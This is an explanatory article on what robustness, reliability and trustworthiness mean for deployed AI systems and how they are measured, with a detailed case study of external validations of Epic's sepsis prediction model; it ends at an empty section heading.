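# Robustness, reliability and trustworthiness of deployed AI systems

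## What robust, reliable and trustworthy mean, and how they are measured

Robustness, reliability and trustworthiness are properties that engineers, regulators and buyers look for in an artificial intelligence (AI) system once people depend on it for real work, such as forecasting the weather, driving a taxi or maintaining a company's database. Most of these systems are built with machine learning, in which a program called a *model* learns its behaviour from examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Developers usually test a finished model on examples kept out of its training and report the share it gets right. This share does not show how often the system will fail in a year of use, how it will handle cases unlike the examples, or whether anyone other than the developer has good reason to depend on it.

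Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, lets engineers verify that aircraft and cars have an extremely low chance of failure. Modern machine learning has no comparable guarantees, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out in a series of briefs on AI safety. Many systems therefore go into use with a risk of failing in situations nobody foresaw.

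### The vocabulary of dependable computing

Much of the terminology comes from people who built telephone exchanges, flight computers and other machines that had to keep running. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) resulted from an effort that committees of engineers began in 1980. The paper first defines the *service* a system delivers as its behaviour as users perceive it. A *failure* occurs when that service departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant for a long time until something activates them.

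For a learned model, the chain might begin when a worker labels ambulances in training photographs as delivery vans, which introduces a fault. The fault has no effect until an ambulance appears in front of the camera. The model then computes a high score for "van" (an error), and the car that depends on the model does not give way (a failure). Avižienis and colleagues add that a service can also fail when the system meets its specification, because the specification did not adequately describe the intended function. This is close to normal for learned models. Nobody can write down in full what makes a shape in a photograph a pedestrian, so the training examples stand in for a specification, and they are always incomplete.

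"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Every system fails sometimes, so the paper also defines a dependable system as one that avoids failures more frequent or more severe than its users can accept. Reliability, or "continuity of correct service", is one attribute of dependability, along with availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Robustness is a more specialised attribute that means dependability with respect to faults from outside the system. The paper describes trustworthiness as essentially the same goal as dependability under another name.

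As a working definition for AI, *reliability* is the probability that a system does what its users require, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. *Robustness* is how well performance holds when inputs or surroundings depart from normal conditions. *Trustworthiness* is the degree to which evidence justifies relying on a system. People may trust a system without such evidence. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence" and note that the acceptance may be unthinking, or even unwilling where there is no alternative.

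Average accuracy, the share of test cases a system gets right, measures none of the three. Two programs that transcribe telephone calls could each be correct on 99 per cent of them, with the first making its errors at random and the second failing on every call from speakers of a particular dialect, who make one per cent of the calls. A speaker of that dialect will never get a correct transcript from the second program, but has about a 60 per cent chance of getting 50 correct transcripts in a row from the first. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, whether a program mishears a greeting or a dose of medicine.

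The gap between accuracy and robustness can be even wider. In July 2026 the mathematician Desmond Higham described on the Royal Society's blog a scan of a handwritten sentence, "A robot may not injure a human being". He and his co-workers changed the scan's pixels so slightly that a human reader sees no difference, but a state-of-the-art AI system then read the sentence as "a robot may *now* injure a human being". Measuring the system's accuracy on ordinary handwriting would not have revealed this weakness.

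Trustworthiness depends on what outsiders can check, so two equally good systems can differ in it. Avižienis and colleagues divide engineering methods into those that make a system better able to deliver its service (preventing and tolerating faults) and those that build justified confidence in that ability (removing faults and forecasting the ones that remain).

### How official texts use the words

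The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its definitions from international standards. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", for a given interval and under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in a variety of circumstances. NIST extends robustness to unanticipated uses, where it expects a system to keep potential harm to people low even if the system cannot do its job.

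NIST defines trustworthiness much more broadly than the engineers of 2004 did. Its definition includes safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness, all of which rest on validity and reliability. NIST calls trustworthiness a social concept that is only as strong as its weakest characteristic. It says accuracy figures should always come with a realistic test set that represents the expected conditions of use. It also says accuracy and robustness can be in tension. A plausible reason is that a model can raise its score by relying on cues that happen to hold in the test data, such as the pasture behind most photographed cows, and then do worse on a cow at the beach. NIST is currently revising the framework.

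The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a research agenda drawn up in 2025 by more than 100 experts from 11 countries, uses the words as names for goals. Officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority explain its structure in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a post on the OECD's website. To obtain systems that are "trustworthy, reliable and secure-by-design", researchers are to follow the classic sequence of safety engineering, which is to specify the desired behaviour, design a system that meets the specification, and verify that it does. A separate strand, control, covers monitoring and intervention, which suggests that verification before release will not catch everything. The officials note that control in engineering means managing a system's behaviour towards a desired outcome despite disturbances, often through feedback.

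*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents have shown prevention to be insufficient, so the new edition devotes a chapter to preparing society for failures. A companion report covers AI *agents*, language models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Doubt about the reliability, security and trustworthiness of agents has become a barrier to their adoption, and the contributors think that no single actor, whether developer, deployer or cloud provider, can secure those properties alone.

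Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed sensitive uses such as remote biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must design these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare a figure for robustness. They must make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and may use redundancy to do so, including backup or fail-safe plans. If the system keeps learning after release, they must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs come back as inputs.

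How much is "appropriate" remains unsettled. The Act does not clearly define accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, according to *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide for engineers. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the same provisions. Technical standards should supply the detail, but they are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses (Annex III of the Act) and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (Annex I), according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. A system already on the market before its date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly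 afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Some of the high-risk AI now in service may therefore never have to meet Article 15.

The texts disagree about whether robustness includes resistance to attack, which can mislead a buyer. Avižienis and colleagues treat an attack as a malicious external fault, so robustness covers it. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* likewise counts digital security risks among the adverse conditions that a robust system withstands. By contrast, Article 15 puts inputs designed to fool a model under cybersecurity, and Higham also reserves robustness for natural or unexpected changes in a system's surroundings and training data. Under his definition, the altered handwriting was a security problem. The broader meaning is more useful for judging a system in service, since a wrong reading does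 the same damage whatever caused it, but a claim of robustness is of little use unless its author specifies what the system is robust against.

### Operating envelope and secure constraints

A machine's *operating envelope* is the range of conditions in which its maker intends it to work and has shown that it does. Suppose the maker of a robot lawnmower has tested it on dry lawns with slopes of up to 20 degrees and states those limits in the manual. Those limits are the mower's operating envelope. The mower may also work well on wet grass at 30 degrees, but nobody has evidence that it will.

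If the navigation software mistakes a flower bed for lawn or heads for the street, a garden wall still stops the mower, and a switch in the casing cuts power to the blades when somebody lifts the machine, whatever the software has computed. These limits, which engineers enforce from outside the component that might err, are *secure constraints*. For an AI model, they are permissions, isolation from other systems, and monitors that can halt it. Casper and Mindermann list "sandboxing" as a research priority, which means confining agents to controlled environments so that mistakes stay contained. The companion report's first principle is "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

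Constraints are attractive because people can inspect them. An engineer can check a simple constraint, such as a wall or a list of permissions, more or less completely, which nobody can do with the millions or billions of learned numbers inside a modern model. But a constraint only limits the damage. The mower can still ruin the roses inside its wall, and evidence that it mows well has to come from tests within that wall. Constraints can also have gaps. Avižienis and colleagues describe a security policy as a set of constraints that technical, managerial or operational controls enforce, and they point out that the fault behind a security breach may lie in the policy itself. They cite a well-known policy that seemed satisfactory but proved deficient because it did not class a certain behaviour as insecure.

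A mower's operating envelope is easy to state because everyone knows roughly what makes mowing hard, but most of the conditions that matter for a model that reads photographs or answers questions are unknown. Lighting and camera angle are obvious candidates, but the model may also depend on some regularity that no human would notice. In practice the test data define the envelope, so it is important to know how well a test score predicts performance under other conditions.

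### What a test score predicts

A score is an average over a sample. If a model labels 9,000 of 10,000 test photographs correctly, then with 95 per cent confidence its accuracy in the whole population lies within 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or about 0.6 percentage points, of the measured 90 per cent. That population includes only photographs from the same kind of source, selected and labelled in the same way as the sample. Adding a million test images would shrink the margin, but it still would not apply to photographs collected differently.

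A model's accuracy can fall in use simply because the mix of inputs differs from the test set. A model that is right on 95 per cent of daytime pictures and 60 per cent of night-time ones scores about 93 per cent on a test set with 5 per cent night-time pictures (0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 60). If half the pictures in use are taken at night, its accuracy drops to 77.5 per cent.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was developed on and the data it receives in use. Statisticians distinguish three kinds, defined in terms of the input x and the correct answer y. A spam filter can illustrate all three.

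- **A shift in the inputs** (covariate shift) changes the distribution of x, while the relation between x and y stays as it was. The filter's users begin to receive mail in Portuguese. Spam is still spam, but the filter has seen little Portuguese.
- **A shift in the frequency of outcomes** (label shift or prior probability shift) changes how common each y is, while spam messages as a group, and genuine messages as a group, look the same as before.
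- **A shift in the relation between them** (concept shift) changes which y goes with a given x. "Your parcel is waiting, click here" once marked a message as a fraud. Then real couriers adopt the same wording.

The second kind can do harm without changing accuracy. Suppose the filter catches 90 per cent of spam and wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine mail. If 500 of 1,000 messages are spam, it flags 450 spam messages and 50 genuine ones, so 10 per cent of its flags are wrong. If only 50 of the 1,000 are spam, it flags 45 spam messages and 95 genuine ones, so about 68 per cent of its flags are wrong. In both cases the filter classifies 90 per cent of messages correctly.

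The kinds also differ in how easily an operator can notice them. An operator can spot Portuguese mail from the inputs alone, without checking any of the filter's answers. When the couriers change their wording, the incoming text may look the same as before, and the operator will discover the problem only by reviewing the filter's decisions and finding genuine mail among the discards.

The best-known demonstration that a benchmark score can fail to carry over to new data comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose 1,000 object classes served for years as the main benchmark for image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, with fresh photographs from the same website and paid workers to check the labels. Across a broad range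 of models, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Models that scored higher on the old set also scored higher on the new one, and their lead was larger there, which is evidence against the explanation that a decade of competition had tuned the models to the old test pictures. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new pictures were slightly harder and the models could not cope with the difference.

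Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found that most of the drop came from how the new set was built. To make the new pictures as easy as the old ones, Recht's team had matched the two sets on how often workers agreed that a picture showed its label. With only a few workers per picture, that rate is a noisy estimate. Selecting pictures with high rates therefore picks up some that scored high by luck, so the new set was harder than its figures suggested. Correcting for this bias left about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained. Much of the blame therefore doesn't belong to the models, but the result still matters to anyone who relies on a test score. A skilled team tried to draw data in the same way as before, and a sampling flaw they didn't notice caused most of the drop.

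Avižienis and colleagues had described a similar problem in fault-tolerant hardware. Designers protect a machine against the classes of fault they assume will occur. If other kinds of fault occur in operation, the protection fails, however well it works against the assumed ones.

### Counting failures

Simple arithmetic shows how much reliability a given amount of testing can establish under the test's conditions. *Dependability foundations*, a set of University of Pisa lecture slides, presents numbers from probability and statistics as a way to justify trust in a computer-controlled system. The most useful of these calculations is for a test with no failures.

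If a system's true failure rate is p, the probability that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability equals 0.05 when n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At any higher failure rate, the system would pass all n trials less than 5 per cent of the time. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

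A thousand trials without a failure thus show only that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. A system with a true failure rate of 0.2 per cent would pass all thousand trials about one time in seven. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, a service that handles ten million requests would fail 30,000 times. A single failure in the thousand trials raises the bound to roughly 0.47 per cent. Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such a failure to support in this way.

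All of this assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the system's actual use, and that the testers recognise failures. A thousand rewordings of one question amount to little more than one trial. Distribution shift breaks the second assumption, and the bound then applies only to the conditions before the shift.

If a task's steps are independent and all of them must succeed, the task's probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. When each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a 69-step task succeeds about half the time and a 100-step task succeeds 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For a 100-step task to succeed nine times out of ten, the error rate per step must fall to about a tenth of that level, so that each step succeeds about 99.9 per cent of the time.

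Independence is a strong assumption here. With each step 99 per cent reliable, the process would succeed 99 per cent of the time if all the failures fell in the same few runs, but never if every run contained exactly one. Any success rate in between is also possible. The calculation also assumes that a single wrong step spoils the result. Avižienis and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to detect an error and return to an earlier correct state. If a checker catches nine errors in ten and the repeated step then succeeds, the effective error rate per step drops to 0.1 per cent and the process succeeds about 90 per cent of the time.

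Duplicating a system can make failures rarer. Two independent systems that each fail once in 100 uses will fail together once in 10,000. As with long tasks, this multiplication assumes that failures are independent, so it overstates the benefit when duplicates can fail for the same reason. Avižienis and colleagues warn of "common-mode failures", which strike several components at once. Identical copies protect against random hardware breakdowns but not against a repeatable design flaw, which calls for separate designs. Two copies of one learned model share every flaw that training left in it, so a second opinion from the same model is weak evidence.

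### Scoring probabilities

Many systems give a probability and leave the decision to a person or another program. For example, a filter may give a 0.9 probability that a message is spam. Scoring such an output as simply right or wrong is too coarse, so three other measures are commonly used.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on each of ten days and it rains on seven of them, the forecasts are well calibrated, as far as ten days can show. If it rains on only four, the forecasts are overconfident.

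*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25.

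| Message | Stated probability of spam | Actually spam? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes (1) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.4 | yes (1) | 0.36 |
| C | 0.6 | no (0) | 0.36 |
| D | 0.3 | no (0) | 0.09 |
| E | 0.1 | no (0) | 0.01 |

Two spam messages and three genuine ones make six pairs. A ranks above all three genuine messages, and B ranks above D and E but not C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The squared differences also happen to add up to 0.83, and dividing that sum by five gives a Brier score of 0.17.

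Halving every probability in the table does not change the order of the messages, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but the Brier score worsens to 0.21 because the filter now understates the chance of spam. This does not matter to someone who only wants to read the most suspicious messages first, but a filter set to delete everything above 0.5 would no longer delete anything. A filter can also be perfectly calibrated and unable to tell one message from another. If it gives every message a probability of 0.4, the true share of spam among the five, its AUROC is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.24.

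AUROC and the Brier score can both mislead when events are rare. AUROC does not depend on how many positives and negatives there are, so it would not have reflected the change that made two in three flags false in the earlier example. The Brier score can be very good even for forecasts that never warn of the event. If an event happens on one day in a hundred, a forecaster who always puts its chance at zero scores 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0.

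## A sepsis alarm tested in hospitals that did not build it

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Antibiotics and fluids save more lives the earlier they start, but doctors often cannot recognize sepsis while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company whose software serves more than half of US hospitals, released a program to warn them. The Epic Sepsis Model computes a score from 0 to 100 from each patient's electronic record every 15 to 20 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital, staff receive an alert.

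The first version was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of learned model. It multiplied each input from the patient's record, such as a laboratory value, by a fixed weight, added up the results and converted the sum into a risk of sepsis. Epic fitted the weights to pooled records from three health care organisations, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Hundreds of hospitals then adopted the model.

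### The Michigan validation

*External validation* means testing a finished model on data from a place or time not used to build it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They reviewed about 38,500 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, as Fierce Healthcare reports in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7 per cent. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's documents. Guessing scores 0.5, so the model's advantage over guessing was at most half of what Epic had reported.

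The hospital used a threshold score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. At that threshold the model flagged 33 per cent of the patients with sepsis (its *sensitivity*) and left 83 per cent of the others unflagged (its *specificity*). It flagged 18 per cent of all patients, but only 12 per cent of those had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Staff already knew about many of the sepsis cases it flagged, and only 7 per cent of all patients with sepsis were flagged by the model but not treated promptly by clinicians.

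Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. Its spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that such a low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to screen broadly, and that ward doctors and nurses should set a higher one to get fewer false alarms. The spokesperson also denied that the model was secret, saying that administrators at customer hospitals can see the full formula and its inputs. Epic is right that a higher threshold would have reduced the number of alerts, but it would also have missed even more cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUROC, which does not depend on any threshold.

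### Which patients count as having sepsis

Much of the gap came from different definitions of a correct prediction. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and hospitals bill inconsistently. Epic had also set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but he objected that a model built this way predicts the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it, and clinicians miss some cases.

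No single definition of sepsis is ready to replace the billing codes. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of Epic's model on 198,494 visits to the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. They compared the same scores for the same patients against different definitions of sepsis. Under the definition most common in research, 5,832 visits involved sepsis and the AUROC was 0.89. Under the definition for public health surveillance, the figures were 3,881 and 0.85, and under the one behind official reports on hospital quality, they were 2,366 and 0.94.

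The research definition, Sepsis-3, also depends on what doctors do. Its computable form requires signs of organ dysfunction, an order for a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated therefore counts as not having sepsis, and a correct alert for that patient counts as a false alarm.

### Inputs that record what doctors have already done

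A blood culture order is good evidence of sepsis because a doctor usually orders one after beginning to suspect an infection. A model that uses such orders will score well in a test on old records, but its alerts will reach doctors who already suspect an infection. Researchers call this problem *label leakage*, when the inputs contain information about the answer that would not yet exist when a prediction could help. The first version of Epic's model was vulnerable to this problem because it used antibiotics as an input.

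Kamran and colleagues measured the effect on 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital from 2018 to 2020. They took the model's highest score for each stay in each of three periods and compared the results. The longest period ran until discharge, and the next ended when the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The shortest ended at that point or at the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, whichever came first. That sign could be an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a substance that builds up when organs lack oxygen).

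| Scores included in the test | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until then, and before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the top row looks excellent but has no clinical value, because it includes scores from after the sepsis had set in. In the bottom row, the model does no better than guessing. Clinicians were already fairly alert and had acted before the patient met the criteria in 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, so an early warning had to come before they acted.

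Leakage explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Less information is also available early in a stay. The median record of a sepsis patient held 22 orders when clinicians first acted and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that model is a fair comparison, about 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop reflects the difficulty of predicting earlier, and the rest reflects Epic's dependence on clinicians' decisions. The scoring method may also explain why Epic's AUROC fell slightly below 0.5, since a period that closes early gives a sepsis patient fewer chances of a high score.

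Evaluations elsewhere also found little warning time. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the model's first version in two county emergency departments and found a median lead time of zero minutes. In *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023) found that clinicians had ordered antibiotics or a blood culture a median of 68 to 145 minutes before a sepsis score reached its more accurate thresholds.

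### Different patients

Patients with sepsis can also be harder to distinguish from other patients in one hospital than in another. The first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This is medically plausible, because a fast pulse and low blood pressure stand out in an otherwise healthy person with a sprained ankle, but many people in intensive care have both for reasons other than sepsis.

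Dutta and colleagues' results show how much the choice of patients can inflate a score. About two thirds of the visits in their test were by people who went home from the emergency department, almost none of whom had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department. A hospital that wants an alarm for its wards would badly overestimate the alarm's performance if it relied on the overall figure.

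Outside tests of the first version have produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of that spread comes from definitions and timing rather than differences between patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that Epic's other models also scored lower, and more variably, in outside tests than in the company's own.

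A model can also perform well in a health system that did not develop it. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, developed by Duke University's health system, in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. Across 205,005 visits, its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960. These figures are not comparable with Michigan's 0.63 for inpatients because most emergency visits are easy to classify, as at Mass General Brigham.

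### Version 2 and local retraining

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the weighted sum with a large set of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It learns from the records of the hospital that will use it, and it predicts sepsis as defined by the Sepsis-3 criteria rather than by billing codes. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

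The most informative test so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, in which Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 visits at four US health systems. Staff received alerts from version 2 while version 1 ran silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. Version 1 had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2 was better at every site and at every threshold. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model flagged 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

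| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC, version 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the vendor's figures and outside results has closed. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, and three of the four sites matched or exceeded that range. The model also no longer fails when the test covers only the period before clinicians first act. At Mass General Brigham, where staff had trained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits, the AUROC of 0.89 was again slightly above Epic's figures.

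It is unknown how much of this improvement comes from local retraining, because Epic also changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the handling of treatment inputs at the same time. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had retrained the model, so there was no copy of version 2 without retraining to compare with. Running both copies on the same patients would settle the matter, but no published study has done so.

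Some of the results are also weaker than they look. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, because these scores are unstable. At Michigan this excluded 30 per cent of the patients with sepsis, so flagging 60 per cent of the rest means flagging about 42 per cent of all cases. In Dutta and colleagues' results, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, although they report no significant loss of performance before treatment. It hardly changed when they used cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off. The new version seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicions than the old one, though perhaps it still depends on them to some extent.

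Better ranking of patients has not yet been proven to improve care. Neither study was designed to measure deaths. Dutta and colleagues cite one hospital study in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44 per cent after the introduction of an alert based on Epic's model. They warn, however, that the study compared periods before and after the alert was introduced and identified sepsis by billing codes. If staff become more watchful and start to record milder cases, the death rate among recorded cases falls even if nobody's treatment improves.

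### Drift

A retrained model fits the hospital as it was when the training data were collected. *Drift* is the gradual change that follows as laboratories buy new equipment, doctors change their habits and new diseases appear. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each week from March to August 2024 and detected no drift. This is reassuring, but it covers only five and a half months, and hospitals keep such software for years.

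The AUROC can also stay level while the workload changes. Kamran and colleagues mention earlier work in which the first version of Epic's model separated sepsis from other cases about equally well among patients with and without Covid-19, although the number of alerts differed greatly. A monthly AUROC report would have missed this difference, which a nurse would have noticed at once.

An alarm in use can alter the records later used to judge it. If an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics as a precaution, the patient then meets part of the Sepsis-3 definition, and the alert is more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it limited, because sepsis rates stayed at their historical level and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model. The test at Mass General Brigham avoided the problem by hiding the scores from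 clinicians.

### Equal scores, different models

Suppose that in one hospital all patients with an abnormal kidney measurement, and no others, have a blood test at night. Let a be 1 if the kidney measurement is abnormal and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the patient had a blood test at night and 0 otherwise. A model that computes the risk as w × a + (1 − w) × b gives the same answers for every w between 0 and 1, because a and b are always equal, so no analysis of this hospital's records can distinguish one value of w from another. If the hospital then starts testing everyone at night, the model with w = 1 works as before, but the model with w = 0 flags every patient.

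This is *underspecification*, in which the training data and the test score do not determine which of many equally good models the developers end up with. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) identified it as a major cause of failures in practice. With leakage, using a cue such as antibiotic orders raises a model's test score, so every well-trained model will tend to share the defect. When the bad cue does not raise the score, as in underspecification, some models depend on it and others do not. Which kind the developers get can depend on the *random seed*, a number that sets a model's starting weights before training.

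In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues used hospital records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict, every six hours, whether a patient would suffer acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. They trained 15 models, using three variants of the same kind of neural network and five random seeds for each. On ordinary test data the models performed almost equally well, scoring between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that weighs cases found against false alarms.

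Doctors diagnose this injury from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Most patients have it measured in the morning as part of a broad set of tests. Patients whose doctors are worried also have it measured at other times, often with fewer other tests. The time of a test and the other tests ordered with it therefore indicate whether a doctor is concerned. The researchers shifted each patient's entire history in the test records by a fixed number of hours, then also deleted the blood tests not directly relevant to kidney injury. These changes should hardly have affected the predictions of a model that relied on the state of the kidneys.

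All the models got worse, and the differences between them widened. Two networks that differed only in their random seed varied greatly in how much their decisions changed, and the changes mostly came at different times in different patients' stays. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that the alterations were not perfectly clean, because kidney function varies somewhat over the day and the deleted tests carry some medical information. That could explain a general decline, but not why near-identical models declined by different amounts.

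The researchers also trained a model without any record of the time, and it scored just as well on the ordinary test. Developers can therefore remove some of these cues without lowering that score, if they know which ones to look for. The experiment suggests that when a hospital retrains its sepsis alarm each year, the new copy may behave differently from the old one even if the two have the same AUROC. D'Amour and colleagues did not test Epic's model, and decision trees may vary less than neural networks do, but a hospital can check its own alarm by altering its records in the same way.

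### How many alerts are right

Whether staff can live with an alarm depends largely on the share of alerts that are right, known as the *positive predictive value*. It follows from the sensitivity, the specificity and the proportion of patients who have the disease, p:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The table applies this to 10,000 patients, with sensitivity fixed at 60 per cent and specificity at 88 per cent, as in Oregon.

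| Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 600 | 1,080 | 36% |
| 640 (6.4%, as in Oregon) | 384 | 1,123 | 25% |
| 180 (1.8%, as at MetroHealth) | 108 | 1,178 | 8% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 30 | 1,194 | 2% |

When sepsis is rarer, a smaller share of alerts is correct even though sensitivity and specificity stay the same, as with the spam filter when spam became rare. A hospital with patients like MetroHealth's that had read about Oregon's results might expect one alert in four to be correct, but only one in twelve would be.

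At MetroHealth, 20 per cent of the alerts were actually right, because the alarm's specificity there was 96 per cent instead of 88. Half the visits lasted about five hours or less, and patients who leave that soon are probably easy to recognise as free of sepsis. Sensitivity and specificity also vary with the patients, so the formula gives a useful first estimate but cannot replace a local test.

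An alert multiplies the odds of disease by a factor called the *likelihood ratio*, which in the table is 0.60 / 0.12, or 5. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, a tool that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised, has a likelihood ratio of 8.3 in its highest risk category, according to *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*. Where 1.8 per cent of patients have sepsis, even a ratio of 8.3 would make only about 13 per cent of alerts correct. Kamran and colleagues cite a suggestion that 60 per cent of alerts being correct might be a reasonable balance between tiring staff and improving decisions. Reaching 60 per cent at Oregon's rate of sepsis, without missing more cases, would require raising the specificity from 88 to more than 97 per cent. At Mass General Brigham, the share of version 2's alerts that were correct never exceeded 50 per cent at any threshold.

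These figures count one alert per visit. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff who want to know whether sepsis will begin within the next 12 hours must deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cuts the total substantially, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate. The researchers recommend that a nurse at the bedside, or the team in a short meeting, sort the true alarms from the false.

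### Approval for a model that will change

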